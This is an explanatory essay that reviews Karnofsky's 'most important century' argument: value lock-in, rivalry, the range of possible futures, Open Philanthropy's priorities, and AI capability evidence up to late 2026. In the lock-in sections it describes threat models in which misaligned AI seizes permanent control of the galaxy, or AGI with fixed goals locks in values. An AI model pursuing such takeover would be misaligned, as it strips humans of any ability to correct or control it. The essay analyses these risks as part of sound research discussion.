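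Even very capable AI might change the world slowly, because people and organisations take time to change how they work. Karnofsky partly addresses this with his closed circuit of industries, because robots that build solar panels for other robots don't need hospitals or schools to reorganise. It would be harder for him to address the problem if AI remained worse at open-ended tasks than at tasks with checkable answers. PASTA has to do both, since it must design better chips, which are easy to test, and choose which research to pursue, which is open-ended.

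### How a society could become permanent

Accelerating growth would bring a strange future sooner, but it wouldn't make any feature of it last. Many emperors would have liked to keep their societies unchanged for ever, and none succeeded. In his second *Weak point in "most important century"* post, published in November 2021, Karnofsky asks what stopped them and whether technology could remove those obstacles.

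Rulers die, and much changes each time power passes to an heir. Digital people needn't age or die, and advanced medicine might achieve the same for biological humans. New generations also bring new values, but a population that was using all the space and energy available to it might barely turn over. Governments have never been able to watch everything, but whoever controls the server on which digital people live can watch and alter all of it, and a ruler could make copies of himself to do the watching. Droughts and shortages matter much less to people who need only computers and electricity. Many governments today want change because they are trying to improve people's lives. Once there is little left to improve, more of them might prefer to keep things as they are.

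Removing these causes of change might let a regime last thousands of years. For it to last billions, Karnofsky relies on digital error correction, which stores several copies of anything important and uses them to undo changes. Suppose a computer keeps three copies of a law, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the computer restores whichever version most copies agree on, the law is lost only if at least two copies are corrupted before the same check, which has about a three-in-a-million chance of happening. With eleven copies, the chance falls below one in a thousand trillion. These figures hold only if the copies fail independently, so the method protects much better against decay than against an intruder who can rewrite every copy at once.

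Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes how a ruler might use this. A community of digital people forms a government, which turns authoritarian and repeals its citizens' basic rights. The head of government then reprograms the virtual environment so that nobody can remove him. If a citizen is about to do something that would change who is in power, the software blocks the action or resets the whole community, including the people, to an earlier state. Someone outside could still destroy the server, but by then it might be light years away from anyone who wanted to do so.

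The same software could guarantee that no dictator ever takes power, or that nobody ever loses certain rights. Error correction preserves whatever its designers choose, so Karnofsky thinks the initial setup of a world of digital people could irreversibly determine whether it is good or bad. He finds lock-in frightening by default, and even well-meant lock-in could make a mistake permanent.

Karnofsky argues that even if a society able to lock itself in chose not to, it would have to keep making that choice, while a few years under a government that wanted lock-in could make it permanent. If the chance of such a government is 1% per century, it is 63% over 10,000 years and more than 99% over 50,000. That makes lock-in likely eventually, but not necessarily before 2100. To explain how it could happen that soon, Karnofsky points out that digital people could run much faster than humans and so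 live through a great deal of history in a few calendar decades. The argument assumes that the 1% never falls, although an open society could use the same tools to keep out anyone who wanted to close it.

Misaligned AI could bring about a permanent future that no human ruler chose. The growth loop would supply it with energy, materials and copies of itself, and if it spread through the galaxy in pursuit of its own objectives, people might never regain control. Karnofsky mostly leaves this case out of his discussion of lock-in to keep things simple. The claim that the AI's objectives would last needs an extra assumption, because a system that acquired its goals by accident in training might acquire different ones later. Humans would have lost their influence even if the AI's goals changed.

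Karnofsky took the argument about error correction from *Value lock-in notes* (2021), informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel assumes that somebody can build a general AI with stable goals, and argues that it could then lock in its values permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman developed the case at length in *AGI and lock-in* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

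The part about institutions fills a gap in Karnofsky's version. Preserving a constitution perfectly is useless if the officials who apply it gradually come to read it differently. Human institutions have always depended on officials whose interpretations shift over time, a problem AI officials with stable goals might avoid. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such stability is feasible, not that anyone will pursue it or that it would have few drawbacks. A regime that suppressed every line of thought that might change its values would have to give up a good deal of philosophy and perhaps some science, and it could fall behind rivals that didn't.

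### Rivals

Hanson's main objection, which he made on his blog Overcoming Bias, was about competition. As Karnofsky reports it, a government with total control at home still has to worry about attack from outside, and better technology doesn't obviously change that. In a conversation that Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Hanson also argues that values have changed a great deal over the history of civilization and that we should expect this to continue.

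Karnofsky concedes that competition might last indefinitely but sees three ways it could end. The great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty. Space settlements could be much easier to defend than to attack. Or the first country or company to develop PASTA could pull so far ahead that nobody could challenge it, because a lead of a few months could equal several centuries of scientific progress.

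The last of these depends on how much automation speeds up research. If research can't exceed a hundred times its present pace, a three-month lead equals at most 25 years of research at today's pace. That could be decisive in a war, but turning three months into several centuries would take a speed-up of a thousand times or more. So the bottleneck objection weakens the argument for lock-in as well as the one for explosive growth.

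Karnofsky describes three kinds of long-run future. In "full discretionary lock-in", governments can permanently fix any features of their societies they choose. In "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry continues and fills the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, which may do little except strive for resources. Karnofsky thinks Hanson's view implies something like this, because Hanson expects the population to grow until nearly everyone has to work constantly to survive. In "true dynamism", the future stays open, perhaps because people have taken deliberate steps to prevent the other two.

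He argues that if all three are possible and events this century determine which one happens, this could still be the most important century of all time, even if the outcome is true dynamism and later events matter enormously. This is a reasonable answer to Hanson, since a galaxy shaped by permanent competition is as hard to escape as one shaped by a dictator. But the argument works only if the outcome is in doubt. If the future would stay open whatever anyone did this century, nobody's actions this century would have kept it open, and the decisive choices might come much later.

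Karnofsky's claim does not depend entirely on lock-in. If digital people or AI systems take over from humans this century but nothing about their world is permanent, the claim still holds in the smaller of its two senses, so he considers lock-in a less serious weak point than full automation. This version of the claim is still urgent, but its scale is much smaller, because without lock-in or some other lasting influence there is little reason to think that anything done now would predictably affect people a billion years away.

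### Very good, very bad or in between

In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky expects a future "either much much better or much much worse" than today. He mentions an end to scarcity, a dystopian race in which people copy themselves to take over the population, and "many in-between and other scenarios". On his summary page, he writes that the future could be "a radical utopia, dystopia, or anything in between".

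Part of the confusion comes from assuming that a strange future must be very good or very bad. 80,000 Hours introduced its interview with Karnofsky by saying that a boring but internally coherent future is an illusion. Even if so, a galaxy full of digital people could be stranger than anything in history and still be only moderately good. The two quotations are compatible if the first compares the future with today and the second compares possible futures with one another. A trillion fairly contented people would be a vast improvement on the present but far short of the best that a galaxy's resources allow.

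The difference matters because of a view associated with the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If futures fall into two groups, nearly worthless and nearly ideal, then the only useful thing to do for the long run is to make the worthless group less likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay published by the research organisation Forethought, names this two-peaked picture "Dichotomy" and argues against it. The essay separates the value of any action into two parts:

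change in expected value = (Px − Pb)·Kb + Px·(Kx − Kb)

P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, K is the average value of the future if we avoid one, and x and b stand for taking the action and for doing nothing useful. The first part of the sum is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from improving the futures without a catastrophe. Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but would also lock in enough authoritarian control to make the whole future 5% worse. If a future without that government has a value of 1, the first part is +0.01 and the second is −0.05. The government would make the world worse off in expectation, although someone who considered only catastrophe would choose it.

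*Beyond Existential Risk* considers three defences of Dichotomy. One is that any decent civilization will gradually find the best way of living. But an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid finding out. Another is that value has a ceiling, so any flourishing civilization comes close to the maximum. Even if goodness has a ceiling, badness doesn't seem to, since ten times as many people in torment is clearly much worse. Terrible futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and making one less terrible would be worth a great deal.

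The remaining defence of Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be over a thousand times better than almost any other likely use, so that anything short of the best would be nearly worthless by comparison. The essay takes no position on whether this is true, but says it wouldn't establish Dichotomy, because different groups could control different parts of space. If a tenth of the galaxy went to people who used it in the best way, the future would have about a tenth of its possible value, and a slightly larger share would make it slightly better.

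Karnofsky's account of lock-in fits a wide spread of possible futures better than it fits two clusters. A government that could lock in any society it liked could lock in a mediocre one, and a treaty that divides the galaxy could leave good and bad societies side by side for billions of years. Misaligned AI comes closest to producing a single cluster of worthless futures, if it fills the galaxy with things that matter to nobody. So there may be one cluster near zero value and a broad range of outcomes above and below it. That is enough to make the stakes as high as Karnofsky says. It also means that avoiding an AI takeover would leave open most of the question of how good the future will be, because much would still depend on who held power when people began to settle space and what rights they gave to digital people.

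## Open Philanthropy's priorities and the record of the forecasts, 2021 to December 2026

Open Philanthropy was acting on much of this view years before Karnofsky published it. Its staff wrote a report on AI as a source of risk in 2015, and Karnofsky explained the new priority in a 2016 post. He put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more, close to the 2021 forecast of more than 10% by 2036. In 2017 the organisation gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. In 2019 it gave $55 million to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University that works on AI policy.

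So the series explained a priority that already existed. Its effect on what Open Philanthropy did next is harder to pin down.

### What the series changed

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, joined Open Philanthropy in early 2019 and came to lead the worldview investigations team. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he recalls an early summary of the hypotheses the team was investigating: "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Cotra's biological anchors, Davidson's semi-informative priors and Carlsmith's own report on how much computation a human brain performs were about "soon". "Fast" meant how quickly AI would improve once it began to take over the work, and "big" covered Davidson's and Roodman's research on growth. "Bad" meant catastrophe, whether from AI that seeks power for itself or from a small group that uses AI to stage a coup.

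Carlsmith writes that Karnofsky's series "summarized and expanded on many threads in this research". Most of the reports on "soon" and "big" were out by the time Karnofsky finished writing. Cotra's report on AI takeover followed in 2022, and Davidson's on the speed of the transition in 2023. This timing helps explain why Karnofsky wrote more in the series about when AI might transform the world than about how it would go wrong.

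The clearest trace of the series in Open Philanthropy's grantmaking is a call for proposals from late 2021. It offered up to $1 million over as long as two years for projects on alignment, the problem of making AI systems that are more capable than their designers but still try to do what they intended. In a section on Open Philanthropy's background views, staff members Nick Beckstead and Asya Bergal told applicants that AI could plausibly do the vast majority of productive work more cheaply than people later this century. They cited Cotra, Davidson and, "more broadly", Karnofsky's unfinished series. Karnofsky's hypothesis was therefore part of the reasoning Open Philanthropy gave applicants, but the reports cited beside it could have supported the same call. Beckstead and Bergal also warned that their section might not represent the views of the whole organisation.

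Open Philanthropy's wider budget shows no sudden turn towards AI. *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, by Karnofsky and Berger, reports more than $400 million in recommended grants for 2021, most of it for GiveWell's top charities and the main existing focus areas, which included AI. The new areas were South Asian air quality, global aid policy and the growth of the effective altruism community. For 2022, Open Philanthropy planned to continue its work in several areas, including AI risk, pandemics, farm animals and scientific research.

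The series is more likely to have affected recruitment, since Karnofsky was writing for people who didn't yet hold the view. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million to SERI MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. By 2025 Open Philanthropy was inviting proposals in six areas of AI governance and running several other calls to bring more people into work on AI risk. The grants show that it was trying to enlarge the field, but not how many people joined because of Karnofsky's blog series.

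Open Philanthropy also ran an AI Worldviews Contest in 2023, which offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. One of the two top prizes went to an essay arguing from interest rates that investors did not expect AGI within thirty years. If they did, they would have less reason to save, because they would expect to be either much richer or dead, and interest rates would be higher.

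### Vigilance, and a job at Anthropic

Karnofsky ended the series with a post titled "Call to Vigilance" instead of the usual call to action. He didn't think anyone knew enough about how to make the transition to advanced AI go well, and he worried that people would do something quickly and then move on. He advised readers to take whatever steps seemed robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a position to act later.

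He followed this advice himself. In 2023 he stepped back from running Open Philanthropy to work directly on AI safety, and he left in April 2024. He became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)* still lists that role and notes that he is not currently prioritising the blog. At Carnegie he wrote about "if-then commitments", under which a company promises that if its models gain a specified dangerous ability, it will have specified safeguards in place before going further. A company can practise vigilance in this way without knowing in advance when the ability will arrive. He joined Anthropic in early 2025 to work on its policy of this kind.

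Huxiu's *起底Anthropic前史* (2026) mentions that Karnofsky is married to a sister of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Karnofsky also works at Anthropic, which is trying to build the technology he warned about. Carlsmith moved there too, in November 2025, to help design the character of its Claude models. These ties matter for the judgement calls, such as whether a safety-minded person does more good inside an AI company or outside it, but they don't affect whether the 2021 argument is sound, since an argument can be checked whoever makes it.

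### Present suffering and in-house research

The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work on poverty and animals helped inspire effective altruism, responded to the "wild" post in an October 2021 column for Project Syndicate, which Common Dreams (2021) reprinted. Singer grants that Karnofsky could be right about our place in history, but worries about what people might do if they believe it. He argues that if the stakes are billions of years of civilization across a galaxy, every present problem short of extinction becomes almost insignificant, and almost any means of improving the odds can seem justified. He points out that Marx never contemplated the crimes that Lenin and Stalin would use Marx's vision of history to justify.

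Singer doesn't accuse anyone of planning atrocities, and he notes that Karnofsky draws no ethical conclusion beyond taking the stakes seriously. Singer proposes choosing ways of reducing extinction risk that also help people alive now or soon. He argues that if this is the hinge of history, few things are more likely to improve its course than reducing poverty and sending more people to school, and that the help will have been worth giving even if this isn't the hinge.

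Open Philanthropy's record partly answers Singer's objection. In 2021 it was still giving heavily to the charities GiveWell recommends, so belief in the hypothesis had not displaced its giving to the poor, although money spent on AI safety can't also buy malaria nets. Singer's proposal also works better for some dangers than for others. Schooling a child takes well over a decade to affect how a country is governed, so it would do little to stop a misaligned system if PASTA arrives sooner. Nearer forecasts also weaken the conflict he sees between helping present and future people, because an AI takeover in the 2030s would kill or disempower people who are alive today. His warning about means still applies. People who believe that the next few years decide everything can use that belief to excuse secrecy, concentrating power and breaking ordinary rules, and the excuse gets stronger as the forecast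 dates get closer.

Another worry is that Open Philanthropy relied on research by its own employees, which supported what it was already funding, and that the team's four hypotheses all supported the same conclusion. The best reply is in Carlsmith's account. One of the team's goals was to let a thoughtful person who didn't trust its staff or advisers follow the reasoning, and either be persuaded or tell them where they had gone wrong. The team took as its example GiveWell's published analyses of malaria nets, which few donors read in full but anyone can spot-check. It knew that most of its audience would not check the reasoning themselves.

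Publication makes errors easier to find, but it can't correct for who chose the questions. Events have, however, provided an outside test of the forecast dates. A funder with a motive to justify its AI grants would be expected to exaggerate how near the technology was, but so far the reports have erred towards dates that were too late. By 2022, Cotra had already moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. This is little evidence about the claims that AI's effects could be "big" or "bad", which nothing has yet tested so directly.

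### What AI can do in late 2026

Much of the best evidence on dates comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It rates a model by its time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same ones, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. It measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unsupervised, since models usually finish much faster than people.

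In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the figure would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March 2026, after one model jumped from about five hours to about twelve, she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Her January guess now looks close, although the comparison is rough because the tasks have changed.

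The speed of the trend is more certain than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The tasks are also tidier than most work. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares estimates based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house figure and 41 times Google's.

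PASTA would also have to decide which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this ability on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model being tested designed each experiment and interpreted the result, while the same coding agent did the programming for every model, so that differences in coding skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt had at most 40 hours on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and measured how much computing time a model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem.

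Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), whereas OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 0.03 in 2023. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. Efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months afterwards. But the quality of the final result, regardless of computing time, has doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

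Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of 540 submissions by models, and none of about 1,600 further experiments, contained a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' submissions didn't either, so the result reflects the limits of 40-hour projects as much as those of AI. Jaffe and Sherburn found a more telling weakness when the scoring method was hidden on four problems, as it usually is in real research. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

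*TasteVal* does not cover the choice of which problem to work on, where the evidence is less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers that human researchers in the same fields went on to publish. The AI agents often identified directions that the field would take but did much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that researchers then pursued. This measures agreement with human researchers, so an AI with a better idea than theirs would be marked down. Kinniment and colleagues' study avoids that problem by using judgements of usefulness instead. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR, whose staff considered none of them useful. But the best recent models had risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline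 above the bar" within a year.

Automated research should show up first in mathematics, which needs no laboratory and whose proofs a computer can check, and it has. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. Many other results had assumed it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published its own refutation the same month, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and reported that a Claude model had found the central algorithm with no human input. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859, followed in November and was also found with AI.

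### The missing explosion

AI may already be speeding up its own development. According to Newsroom America, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Davidson, whose report on explosive growth Karnofsky relied on, responded in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He now expects AI to automate AI research much sooner than he did before. He is only moderately more inclined to think that progress would then keep accelerating by itself, because shortages of computing power for experiments could still hold it back. His caution is consistent with how bottlenecks work, since research can go twice as fast even if nearly half of the original work is still done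 at human speed.

The wider economy shows no sign of explosive growth. World output grew by a little over 3% in 2025, according to the International Monetary Fund, which expected a similar rate for 2026. At that rate the economy doubles in about 23 years, compared with less than three under explosive growth.

Karnofsky predicted explosive growth only once AI could do essentially all of the work of research, which it can't yet do, so ordinary growth doesn't refute him. Transformative AI isn't overdue either, because his 10% chance of its arrival by 2036, spread evenly over the years, implies only about a 4% chance by now. But according to Davidson, unusually fast automation should raise growth before it is complete, and software and mathematics have changed quickly enough to make that worth watching for. If AI comes to do most research and world growth still stays near 3% for another decade,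 the growth argument will be in doubt, even if the forecasts of AI prove accurate.
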